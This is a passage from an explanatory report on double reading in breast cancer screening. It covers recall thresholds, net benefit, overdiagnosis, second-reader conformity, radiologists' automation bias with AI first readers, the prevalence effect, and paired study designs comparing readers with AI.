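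Older evidence falls between the English and Dutch extremes. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) drew on cohort studies that mostly used film mammograms and various rules for resolving disagreements. Double reading found 37 more cancers per 100,000 mammograms and led to 482 more recalls, or 13 per extra cancer, though the data were also compatible with no increase in recalls. The guideline panel noted that double reading helped more when the readers were less experienced.

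### A better reader or a lower threshold

Any reader can find more cancers by recalling more women, so an increase in both is hard to interpret. Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2010) describe this ambiguity as common in mammography research, where a new method often raises both detection and false positives. In the Netherlands, the second reader might have increased detection only because more women were recalled, which a single reader could have done for less money.

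We can think of a reader as forming some degree of suspicion about each mammogram and recalling the woman if that suspicion passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold leads to more recalls and more cancers found, which moves the reader along a curve of cancers found against recalls. A better reader has a higher curve, finding more cancers for the same number of recalls.

Groups of readers can recall more women without finding more cancers. Geertse, Tetteroo and colleagues (2025) compared 12 Dutch reading units in *Applying the “positive predictive value–recall diagram” to monitor performance and provide recommendations*. Among women attending their first screen in 2014, one unit recalled 12.4% and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, while another recalled 3.6% and found 8.6 per 1,000. Each unit screened only a few thousand such women, so chance could explain much of the difference in detection.

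Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening* that routine records give only one point on a reader's curve, because readers record a decision but not how suspicious they were. In their study, ROCS, 21 Dutch radiologists rated their suspicion during normal work. For each mammogram they read, they swiped a tablet at a point between "normal" and "malignant", and the software turned the position into a score from −100 to +100. They were to score above zero if they wanted to recall the woman. Researchers could then move the cut-off and see how many women each reader would have recalled and how many cancers they would have detected.

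Van der Waal and colleagues published the results, which cover 40,829 readings. Raising a single reader's recall rate by half a percentage point would find 0.14 more cancers per 1,000 women, and raising it by a full point would find 0.29 more. Lowering it by half a point would find 0.27 fewer. The readers' recall rate was just above the level where further increases start to find fewer additional cancers.

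The second reader in the earlier Dutch study raised the recall rate by 0.62 percentage points and found 0.83 more cancers per 1,000. On the ROCS curve, a lone reader who recalled that many more women would find about 0.18 more cancers per 1,000. The second reader therefore found between four and five times as many extra cancers for the same number of extra recalls.

This comparison somewhat favours the second reader. The ROCS follow-up counted only cancers found at the screen or within two years, so it left out any that both readers missed and that were first found at the next screen. A lone reader with a lower threshold might have caught some of those. The studies also cover different years, and the first readers in the earlier one already recalled 3.0% of women, which would put them further along the flat part of the curve. But a lower threshold would match the second reader only if the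 ROCS estimate were nearly five times too low.

The ROCS scores also suggest why a second reader does better. Radiologists gave women with cancer scores across the whole range, including some near the "normal" end. Lowering the threshold slightly would catch only those extra cancers the reader already had doubts about, whereas a second reader may see one the first never noticed.

Data on interval cancers also suggest that double reading avoids more cancers per extra recall than a higher recall rate does. *Fewer Recalls Associated with Higher Rates of Interval Breast Cancers* (2018), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study by Elizabeth Burnside and colleagues of 5.1 million British screens at 84 centres. Centres with lower recall rates had more interval cancers, and the team estimated that avoiding one would take 80 to 84 additional recalls. In the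 European guideline's figures, double reading avoided 48 interval cancers per 100,000 mammograms with 482 extra recalls, or about 10 recalls each. Differences between centres and between studies could distort either ratio, but they are unlikely to explain all of an eightfold gap.

The English result can be interpreted without a curve because changing a threshold cannot raise detection and lower recall at the same time. If the first reader had lowered their recall rate to 4.08%, the rate after arbitration, they would have found fewer cancers, and the second reader's advantage in detection would have been larger.

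### Net benefit

Even if the second reader is better value than a lower threshold, the Dutch programme still has to decide whether 82 more cancers justify 530 more false alarms. The net benefit that Vickers and colleagues describe puts both on one scale. If finding one cancer is worth accepting R false alarms, then per 1,000 women,

net benefit = cancers found − (false alarms / R).

Net benefit is measured in cancers found, so a net benefit of 5 is as good as finding five cancers with no false alarms. The table shows the net benefit for the Dutch figures at two values of R.

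| Per 1,000 women | First reader | Both readers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.22 | 7.05 | +0.83 |
| False alarms | 23.35 | 28.70 | +5.35 |
| Net benefit if a cancer is worth 5 false alarms | 1.55 | 1.31 | −0.24 |
| Net benefit if a cancer is worth 20 false alarms | 5.05 | 5.61 | +0.56 |

On the same data, the second reader is harmful at one exchange rate and useful at the other. The break-even point is 6.5 false alarms per extra cancer found. In England, double reading found more cancers and caused fewer false alarms, so the second reader was useful whatever the value of R.

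A programme could ask women or doctors how many false alarms they would accept to find one more cancer, or infer the number from what readers already do. Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013) inferred it, which assumes that readers have chosen the best threshold for their goals. The ROCS figures allow a simple version of this inference. If Dutch readers cut their recall rate by half a percentage point, they would avoid about 18 false alarms for each additional cancer missed, and if they raised it by the same amount, they would cause about 35 for each additional cancer found. Since they do neither, they act as if finding a cancer is worth between 18 and 35 false alarms. At any value in that range, the second reader in the earlier study has a positive net benefit, of 0.5 to 0.7 cancers per 1,000 women.

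This reasoning is partly circular because it judges current practice by assuming that it is correct. Van der Waal and colleagues themselves say that the programme could consider raising individual recall rates by up to half a point. A single exchange rate also treats all false alarms alike. Of the 612 women whom only the second Dutch reader flagged, 422 needed only more imaging and 190 had a biopsy. Gommers lists anxiety, lower quality of life and a lower chance of attending future screening among the harms of false alarms, and these harms may well be greater for women who had a biopsy.

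Net benefit also leaves out the cost of the readings themselves. *Using relative utility curves to evaluate risk prediction* (2009) proposes a "test threshold", the minimum number of tests one would have to be willing to trade for one true positive. If 20 false alarms count as much as one cancer found, the Dutch second reader gained 0.56 net cancers per 1,000 readings, so the threshold is about 1,800 second readings per cancer. Readings are cheap in the Netherlands, where the whole screening examination cost €66 in 2014 and less than 10% of that went on the radiologists. If the two readings cost the same, each cost at most €3.30, and 1,800 cost at most about €6,000. That excludes the cost of examining the extra women at the clinic.

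### Whether the extra cancers matter

This section has so far counted every cancer found as a benefit, but some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, or the woman would have died of something else first. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. It does harm because guidelines recommend treating all breast cancers and nobody can tell which ones are harmless. Gommers reports that estimates vary widely but generally put overdiagnosis at up to 10% of cancers found through screening.

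The share may be higher among cancers that only one reader flagged. These cancers are more often ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. The invasive ones tend to be smaller and of lower grade, meaning their cells look less abnormal.

| | England: only second reader flagged | England: first reader flagged | Norway: one reader flagged | Norway: both readers flagged |
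|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCIS | 30.5% | 22.0% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Size of invasive cancers | 14.2 mm (mean) | 16.7 mm (mean) | 11 mm (median) | 14 mm (median) |
| Grade 1 (lowest), of invasive cancers | 32.3% | 24.7% | 38.0% | 28.9% |
| Grade 3 (highest), of invasive cancers | 14.9% | 20.9% | 13.1% | 23.9% |

The English figures come from Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, with the grades as Yee gives them, and the Norwegian figures come from Martiniussen and colleagues. In both countries the cancers had also spread to the lymph nodes less often. In the Dutch study, 59% of the second reader's extra invasive cancers were grade 1, against 40% of the first reader's. The other differences were not statistically significant, but with only 82 extra cancers the study could easily have missed real differences.

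Successful early detection would also produce much the same pattern. Screening is meant to find cancers while they are small and before they spread, and a single reader is more likely to miss a small tumour. Most of the extra cancers that second readers found were not obviously trivial. In England, about 70% were invasive, and 57% of the DCIS cases were high grade.

Enough overdiagnosis would cancel the second reader's value. If finding one cancer is worth 20 false alarms, the 530 Dutch false alarms offset the benefit of finding 26.5 cancers. If finding an overdiagnosed cancer has no value, the second reader still has a positive net benefit unless more than two-thirds of the 82 extra cancers were overdiagnosed. If each overdiagnosis does as much harm as a useful detection does good, the limit falls to about a third. If all the DCIS and none of the invasive cancer was overdiagnosed, the share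 would be 26%, which is below both limits. The second reader therefore probably has a positive net benefit, though only a small one under the harsher assumption.

Better evidence comes from cancers found after a reader's suspicion was dismissed. The 117 interval cancers that Martiniussen and colleagues found after such dismissals were serious, with a median size of 20 mm. Half were grade 3, and 42% had reached the lymph nodes. Some may have been unrelated to what the reader had flagged, and cancers that surface between screens are bound to be the faster-growing ones. The 277 cancers found at the next screen were much milder. Their median size was 14 mm, 20% had reached the lymph nodes, and they closely resembled the cancers found at that screen in women whom both readers had passed. Acting on a single reader's flag would probably have made a small difference to many of these women and a large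 difference to a few.

If the extra cancers were mostly harmless, finding them would not reduce interval cancers. In the three cohort studies that the European Commission used, double reading was associated with 22% fewer interval cancers (95% confidence interval 5% to 36%). This is the strongest sign that second readers catch cancers that would soon have caused symptoms, although all three studies used film mammograms and followed women for only 12 to 24 months. The guideline panel found no estimates of the effect on deaths. Ten members voted to call the benefits of double reading "small" and nine voted for "moderate".

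### The reader who works alone

None of the three programmes had a single-reading arm. Researchers assumed that a lone reader would have made the same decisions as the first reader. But first readers knew that a colleague would read after them, which may have changed how they read. The Dutch study lists this among its limitations, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues give policymakers a similar warning.

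The bias could run in either direction. A first reader who knows that a second reader will check the case might take less care and miss cancers that a lone reader would have caught, so the records would overstate what the second reader adds. Or the first reader might work harder because a colleague will see any mistake, and the records would understate it.

Arbitration could also change the first reader's threshold for flagging a case. An English first reader can flag a doubtful case knowing that someone else will probably clear it if it is harmless. Without arbitration, the same reader might recall fewer women, and the fall from 4.76% to 4.08% would be smaller. The Norwegian score of 2 is an extreme example because it is meant to send probably benign cases to a meeting, which a lone reader wouldn't have.

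A different threshold could not explain the whole advantage of a second reader. A lone English reader who recalled fewer women would also find fewer cancers. To match the second reader's contribution in the Dutch data, the first reader would have had to find 13% more cancers without recalling many more women, which would take better reading, not just a different threshold. Whether working alone improves reading that much is unknown.

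The United States relies on single reading and has a recall rate of about 10%, compared with 2.3% in the Netherlands in 2024. Gommers attributes part of that gap to differences in screening practice and to fear of being sued over a missed cancer, so the comparison doesn't show what a Dutch or English radiologist would do without a colleague.

An English study called POSTBOx uses data from periods when a single reader made the decision, so it doesn't have to rely on a hypothetical one. According to the Health Research Authority's *Second film-readers and Test threshold relaxation in Breast Screening*, it aims to separate the effect of adding a second reader from the effect of recalling more women, and to measure interval cancers and overdiagnosis as well as detection. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Patient Outcomes from Second Film-readers and Test Threshold Relaxation in Breast Screening* lists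 it as completed, with records on 13.1 million women who attended between 1988 and 2016. English screening moved from one reader to two over those years, but also from film to digital images, so the analysis has to separate the second reader's effect from those of other changes.

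## How seeing another opinion changes the reviewer

In the CO-OPS trial, second readers at most of the English centres could see the first reader's decision, so they may sometimes have agreed out of deference.

### When second readers can see the first decision

In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Jennifer Cooper and colleagues compared second reading with and without sight of the first reader's opinion, using the trial's records on 1,119,191 women from 43 centres. The screening software can blind the second reader by masking the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered". Second readers were blinded for 34% of the women.

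| | Second reader blinded | Second reader could see the first decision |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 382,490 | 736,701 |
| First reader wanted to recall | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Readers disagreed, all women | 3.57% | 3.37% |
| Readers disagreed, first reader wanted to recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Readers disagreed, first reader did not | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.1% | 20.6% |
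| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |

When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, second readers disagreed in 38.6% of cases if they were blinded to that decision and in 33.0% if they could see it. When the first reader did not want to recall her, second readers disagreed in 1.7% of cases whether or not they could see the decision. The 1.7% figures are calculated from the published totals.

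Overall disagreement hardly changed because first readers want to recall only about one woman in 20. A manager comparing overall agreement would have seen 96.4% with blinding and 96.6% without, and had little reason to suspect that second readers were going along with first readers' recalls.

When a second reader goes along with a recall, the case can miss arbitration. Suppose a first reader recalls a woman because of a harmless shadow. If a blinded second reader judges the same image normal, an arbitrator can resolve the disagreement and clear her. If the second reader sees the first decision and goes along with it, a centre that arbitrates only disagreements will call her straight to the clinic. If the second readers who could see the first decision had disagreed with recalls as often as the blinded ones did, there would have been about 2,200 more disagreements among the 736,701 women whose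 images they read.

The outcomes fit this account. With blinding, centres recalled fewer women, a higher share of those recalled had cancer, and detection was about the same. But blinding was not randomised. Of the 43 centres, 14 used it almost always, 23 almost never, and only six mixed the two. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, and they can't have been copying the second reader, who had not yet decided. The difference in recall rate with and without blinding was 0.26 percentage points for first readers, more than half the 0.45 points for second readers. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the centres that blinded may have had more experienced readers or served different women, or that first readers behave differently when they know a colleague will see their opinion.

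At the six mixed centres, blinding was also associated with fewer recalls (12% lower odds), so differences between centres probably don't fully explain the association. But readers at those centres chose when to use blinding, and may have chosen it for different kinds of work.

The evidence that second readers conformed is stronger than the evidence about how conforming affected recalls. Second readers at the centres without blinding did not flag more of the women whom the first reader had passed, as they should have if readers there were simply more willing to recall women. First readers at those centres also flagged more women, presumably including more doubtful cases, which should have led to more disagreement over recalls.

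The harm from conformity depends on the recall rule. Cooper and colleagues summarise a Dutch comparison in a programme that recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. Without blinding, sensitivity was 76% rather than 83%, and there were 2.1 interval cancers per 1,000 screens rather than 1.5. Under that rule, copying a recall has no effect, because the programme recalls the woman anyway. The lower sensitivity suggests that the second readers also flagged fewer women when they could see that a colleague had found nothing.

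### When the first reader is an AI

Eloïse Sossavi, who led the review of AI's uses in screening described earlier, has also studied how radiologists respond when the first opinion comes from an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The second readers could see boxes that a first reader had drawn around suspicious areas. In a random half of cases the first reader was a commercial AI, and in the rest it was one of five other radiologists. In a separately chosen random half of cases, the researchers told the second reader whether the boxes came from an AI or a person. Second readers could accept, dismiss or add boxes, and their decision was final. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, the company that makes the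 AI.

| Results per breast | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's accuracy alone | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Agreement between first and second reader | 80.3% | 92.8% |
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |

(The study's abstract lists the final AI-first results as if they were the AI's own.)

The second readers disagreed with the AI nearly three times as often as with a radiologist. They had more errors to correct after the AI because, with its threshold set to match the radiologists' sensitivity, it wrongly flagged 28.5% of the breasts without cancer, compared with 15.5% for the radiologists. Second readers added much more after the AI, raising accuracy by roughly 7 percentage points compared with half a point after a radiologist, but the process as a whole was still less accurate than when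 a radiologist read first.

Second readers also treated the AI's opinions more sceptically than a radiologist's. Among first reads that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first, mainly because second readers removed more of its false flags. But in 13 readings they also dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, whereas they never dismissed one that a radiologist had marked. For comparison, in 20 readings the second reader caught a cancer that the first reader had missed, and in 32 both readers missed one.

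Second readers corrected a first-reader error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had read first, and in 13.6% when they did not. The abstract attributes the increase to knowing that the first reader was an AI, but these rates appear to combine AI and human first reads. They therefore show that second readers scrutinized the first read more when they knew its source, but not whether it mattered that the source was an AI. Knowing the source made little difference to the number of cancers wrongly dismissed (seven when it was disclosed, six when it was concealed).

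These radiologists had received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes before they started, which may be why they deferred to the AI so little. Participants in other experiments deferred much more.

### Wrong flags and wrong all-clears

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. In breast screening, a reader may accept the AI's flag on a healthy breast and recall the patient unnecessarily, or may relax after the AI finds nothing and so miss a cancer that the AI also missed.

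A much-cited early experiment on mammograms did not separate the two in its main result. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly produced by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

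The experiment compared wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with unaided reading, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, points out that the AI was also simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to purported AI advice rather than to a system in clinical use.

A newer experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues also varied when the advice appeared. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists assessed 200 mammograms while the researchers secretly shifted 30% of a real AI's recommendations by one category. When the recommendation came first, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of those cases. Some of these would have been errors anyway, since they were wrong on about 14% of the unaltered cases when working alone. When the radiologists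 gave their own assessment first, they then abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases.

The second result implies that asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer offers little protection if they can then change their minds. The process also has to keep the first answer and have someone else settle any disagreement, as in arbitration after blinded double reading.

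Pesapane's readers followed wrong advice about half as often when they also saw a heatmap of the image areas that had influenced the AI. The heatmap's real benefit may be smaller, partly because the heatmap sessions came last, when the readers had already had practice. Also, if the researchers altered only the recommendation, the heatmap would still have reflected the AI's original output and could have exposed the mismatch. When a real AI makes a mistake, its heatmap may be consistent with that mistake.

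Wrong flags seem to mislead novices most. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, showed nine radiologists brain scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these sites as certainly clear without the AI, but only 23% with it. The most experienced readers gave that rating to 63% both times. Two of the nine said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI's flag for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so people may sometimes approve a flag they don't believe.

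Experience protects readers less when the AI wrongly clears a case. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten NHS readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, assess 60 cases alone and then again with a commercial AI six weeks later. The researchers chose 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged. On the missed cancers, median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten of 14) without the AI to 39% (five or six of 14) with it.

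A human who checks an AI can add detection only by finding cancers that the AI missed, and seeing the AI's output cut readers' ability to do that by nearly half. Eye-tracking showed that readers also searched these images less, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. The difference is small, and every reader did the AI session second, but it is consistent with readers looking less carefully where the AI had marked nothing.

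The same readers did better with the AI on healthy women whom it had wrongly flagged, correctly passing 39% of them, compared with 21% alone. This is possibly because the AI displayed any mark scoring at least 10 out of 100, so some low-scoring flags may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example where the AI's marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked that mammogram for recall on their own, but only two did so after seeing the scores.

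Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar pattern in a larger set of 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Three radiologists double-read the mammograms and reached consensus, first without an AI and then with one from the same company. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed. The AI influenced them almost entirely towards passing mammograms they had flagged. Across the first and second readings, they changed 168 flags to passes and only six passes to flags. About a third of the 168 changes to a pass were for women with cancer.

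Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias that could produce such results. In the first, the AI pulls readers towards its own threshold, so they make fewer errors of one type and more of the other. In the second, it makes them worse at telling cancer from normal tissue. The first kind might be useful if a programme wants its readers to recall fewer women. Their results look mostly like the first kind, because the radiologists' specificity and sensitivity both moved towards the AI's, which were 96% and 69%.

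These experiments don't show that readers do worse with an AI overall, because the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. In Taib's test, the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support, and that they looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Searching this way is efficient when the AI marks the right place, but it makes radiologists less likely to notice a cancer elsewhere.

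In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists graded 115 slides of throat biopsies with and without an AI. With the AI, agreement between pathologists (average kappa) rose from 0.62 to 0.74, and their accuracy on invasive cancer rose from 90% to 93%. But on six slides the AI missed a cancer and at least one pathologist missed it too. For four of those six, pathologists had made the correct diagnosis without the AI. Much of the extra agreement came from better diagnoses, but some came from shared mistakes, and kappa cannot distinguish the two.

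One possible remedy is an AI that indicates when readers should not rely on it. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports conference results for a system that sorts cases into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain group, for which radiologists should use their own judgement. Sensitivity was above 90% with this guidance, 73% with a standard AI and 62% with no AI. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said the approach still needs larger reader studies. It also would not help with cancers that the AI wrongly sorts into the reliable negatives.

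### Rare targets and missed targets

Reviewers would face another difficulty even if they never saw the AI's answer. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Volunteers could look for as long as they liked, so the misses were not caused by images disappearing during a lapse of attention. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and become more reluctant to call something ambiguous a target. Some errors may also come from the habit of pressing the "no" button.

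A reviewer of AI decisions is searching for the AI's errors, which become rarer as the AI improves. Wolfe's figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer misses 16% of the errors, the reviewer catches 8.4 errors per 100 cases. If the AI improves until it is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer then misses 30% of the errors, the reviewer catches 0.7 per 100 cases, compared with 0.84 if the miss rate had stayed at 16%. The reviewer's value falls mostly because there are fewer errors to find, and the prevalence effect makes the fall somewhat steeper.

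An AI that sorts mammograms before people read them also changes how common cancer is in each pile. Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that clearing half of all mammograms would only double the prevalence among the rest, from about 0.4% to 0.8%. He said it would be interesting to know whether readers behaved as if the increase were much larger. Readers given a pile labelled "low risk" might also be less inclined to flag anything in it.

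### Measuring attention with seeded cases

Testing whether the prevalence effect occurs in real screening requires cases with known answers that radiologists believe are real. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the routine work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital over nine months. The mammograms had invented names and matching records. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on one, the researchers revealed that the case was not real. No radiologist reported recognising one beforehand. Six of the 14 later read all 100 in a single session, knowing that it was a study.

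The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the study session. All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, so those seven were clearly visible. False alarms were less common in routine work (20% versus 27%), as one would expect if readers are more reluctant to flag cancers when they are rare, but that difference was not statistically significant.

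Seeded cases, which contain deliberately planted errors, can show whether a reviewer who approves 98% of an AI's decisions would notice mistakes. The agreement rate alone can't show this. Some airport X-ray machines similarly insert an image of a weapon or bomb into the scan of a real bag, then notify the screener that the threat was artificial.

The UK's PERFORMS scheme gives mammogram readers sets of difficult cases with known answers and lets them compare their results with their colleagues'. The readers know they are being assessed, so PERFORMS measures how well they can read when they expect to find cancer. Test cases hidden among routine ones come closer to measuring how well they read on an ordinary day.

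Estimating a miss rate precisely requires many seeded cancers. Evans and colleagues' estimate of 30% rests on 15 misses among 50 cancers, so the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 44%. Each radiologist saw about eight seeded cases, far too few to estimate an individual miss rate. Measuring one reader's miss rate to within five percentage points would take more than 300 seeded cancers. English readers must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and adding 300 cancers to that number would raise the prevalence from about 1% to more than 6%. The reader might then become more alert, and the measured miss rate would no longer apply to ordinary work. Evans and colleagues kept prevalence to about 1% by adding cases slowly and pooling the results from all the radiologists.

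If seeding makes reviewers more alert, it might also improve their work, but the evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven laboratory attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce misses of rare targets. Only one worked, inserting bursts of common targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 experiment, inserting extra targets was no better for sensitivity than having a second person screen the images.

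### Do readers behave differently on tests?

Nearly all the AI experiments above were open tests, and a common objection is that such tests don't reflect clinical behaviour. Readers soon notice that cancer is common in a test set, and they know that no patient will be called back because of a false alarm. When the 758 mammograms in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study were first read in routine screening, radiologists recalled 61% of the women with cancer and only 6 of the 379 without. In the test, the study's radiologists, reading without an AI, recalled 81% of the women with cancer and 124 of the 379 without. They were not the radiologists who had done the screening, and they had no earlier images to compare, but such a large rise in false alarms suggests a much lower threshold for recall. When Sossavi and colleagues adjusted their results to a realistic cancer rate, the second readers would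 have recalled 168 to 208 women per 1,000, several times the English rate.

Evans and colleagues faced the same objection, because their two settings differed in more than prevalence. They replied that radiologists should be more motivated when they believe the patients are real, which would have led to fewer misses in the clinic, but they missed more there. They also noted that the pattern matched laboratory experiments in which only prevalence changes. The reply about motivation is incomplete, because radiologists in a clinic also have reasons to avoid false alarms that don't exist in a test. Whatever caused the gap, the 30% miss rate is still informative for anyone auditing reviewers because it came from routine work.

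Sossavi and colleagues instead argue that because cancer was equally common in all arms of their study, a comparison between randomised arms should be valid even if the absolute rates are unrealistic. That holds for the readers in the test, but it applies to screening only if the rarity of cancer there doesn't change how people respond to an AI, and it might. Where cancer is rare, most of an AI's flags are false, and readers may learn to dismiss them. Its all-clears are nearly always right, which could make readers trust them more than they did in the test.

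## Paired studies: readers and AI judge the same mammograms

Several studies have compared readers with an AI on ordinary screening mammograms, which avoids the artificial conditions of a reading test. In these paired studies, the readers and the AI judge the same women's images, and the readers make their first decision without seeing the AI's. Researchers can then see which cancers both flagged and which only one flagged.

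### Comparing two judges without checking every woman

Since women with normal-looking mammograms don't normally get biopsies, researchers usually settle for a screen-positive design, which Alonzo, Braun and Moskowitz, in *Small sample estimation of relative accuracy for binary screening tests*, call more ethical than verifying everyone. It works as follows:

1. Both judges assess every mammogram.
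2. If at least one flags it, the woman becomes a candidate for further tests. In breast screening, a human panel often decides first whether the flag justifies a recall.
3. If neither flags it, she gets a normal result and no further tests.
4. The researchers compare the judges on the cancers that the tests confirm.

Suppose that a reader and an AI judge 10,000 women, with these invented results for the women who have cancer:

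| Women with cancer | AI flagged | AI did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Reader flagged | 40 | 10 |
| Reader did not flag | 15 | x (unknown) |

The reader flagged 50 of the 65 + x cancers and the AI flagged 55, so their sensitivities are 50/(65 + x) and 55/(65 + x). If x is 5, these are 71% and 79%. If x is 35, they are 50% and 55%. Researchers can't tell from the study which value of x is right, but the ratio of the two sensitivities, called the relative sensitivity, is 55/50, or 1.10, whatever x is, because both have the same denominator. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* (1997) notes that researchers can compare false positive rates in the same way, since the reader and the AI judged the same women without cancer.

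The table also shows marginal value directly. The AI finds 15 cancers the reader missed, and the reader finds 10 the AI missed. Neither number depends on x, the number of cancers both missed. That number matters only for deciding whether a further check would be worthwhile, and estimating it from the other three cells means using the capture-recapture method that failed badly on the English data.

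The usual significance test for such a table, McNemar's test, also ignores most of it. If the two judges are equally sensitive, a cancer that only one of them flagged is as likely to be the reader's as the AI's, like the toss of a coin. With b cancers flagged only by the AI and c only by the reader, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

Here the statistic is 25/25, or 1, which is well within the range of chance (p = 0.32). The calculation doesn't use the 40 cancers that both flagged or the total of 10,000 women, so the result of a very large paired study can depend on a few dozen cancers.

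### Giving most people only one test

Alonzo and Kittelson (2006), in *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests*, proposed a cheaper variant. Each person is randomly assigned which test to take first, and only those who test positive go on to the other test and to verification.

It may seem that this loses the comparison, since nobody who passes the first test takes the second. But among people with the disease, the share who test positive on both A and B equals the sensitivity of A times the share of A's finds that B also detects. It also equals the sensitivity of B times the share of B's finds that A also detects. Setting these equal gives

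sensitivity of A / sensitivity of B = (share of B's finds that A detects) / (share of A's finds that B detects).

One arm of the trial gives the numerator of the relative sensitivity and the other gives the denominator. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) applies this method to IMPROVE, a Dutch cervical screening trial that compared samples women took themselves with samples taken by a doctor. Of 72 women whose serious abnormality first showed up on the self-taken sample, 69 also tested positive on the doctor's sample. Of 41 women whose abnormality first showed up on the doctor's sample, 39 also tested positive on the self-taken one. The relative sensitivity of self-sampling was therefore (39/41)/(69/72), or 0.99.

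Alonzo and Kittelson's original estimator pools the two arms, which is valid only if the disease is equally common in both. That was doubtful in IMPROVE, where 93% of the women assigned to self-sampling returned a sample but only 77% of the others did. The ratio above doesn't depend on this condition, but it is slightly less precise.

The variant needs about twice as many people as a fully paired study but far fewer second tests. It also lets researchers compare later disease in people cleared by each test, which they can't do in a fully paired study because they investigate anyone either test flags. For mammograms it would mainly save reading time, since the reader and the AI use the same images. In the main AI studies, however, people have read all the mammograms.

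### ScreenTrustCAD

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the paired trial that comes closest to measuring what a human adds to an AI. The trial, ScreenTrustCAD, covered 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI from the company Lunit each judged every mammogram, and neither radiologist saw the other's decision or the AI's. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists held a consensus discussion, in which they could see the AI's score and markings, and decided whether to recall the woman.

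Since the researchers knew who had flagged each woman, they could work out the results for other combinations of readers. A combination counts as detecting a cancer if at least one of its members flagged the woman and the hospital then diagnosed her within three months.

| | Two radiologists | AI and one radiologist | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for consensus | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
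| Recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Recalled, no cancer found | 1,379 | 1,295 | 615 | 1,447 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

Replacing the second radiologist with the AI gains the 19 cancers that only the AI flagged and loses the eight that only the second radiologist flagged. McNemar's statistic is 11²/27, or 4.5, and a value at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the two were equally sensitive. (The paper's p-value of 0.017 is half of this because it corresponds to a one-sided test.) The AI had marked the site of the cancer in all 19 cases, so these were not lucky guesses.

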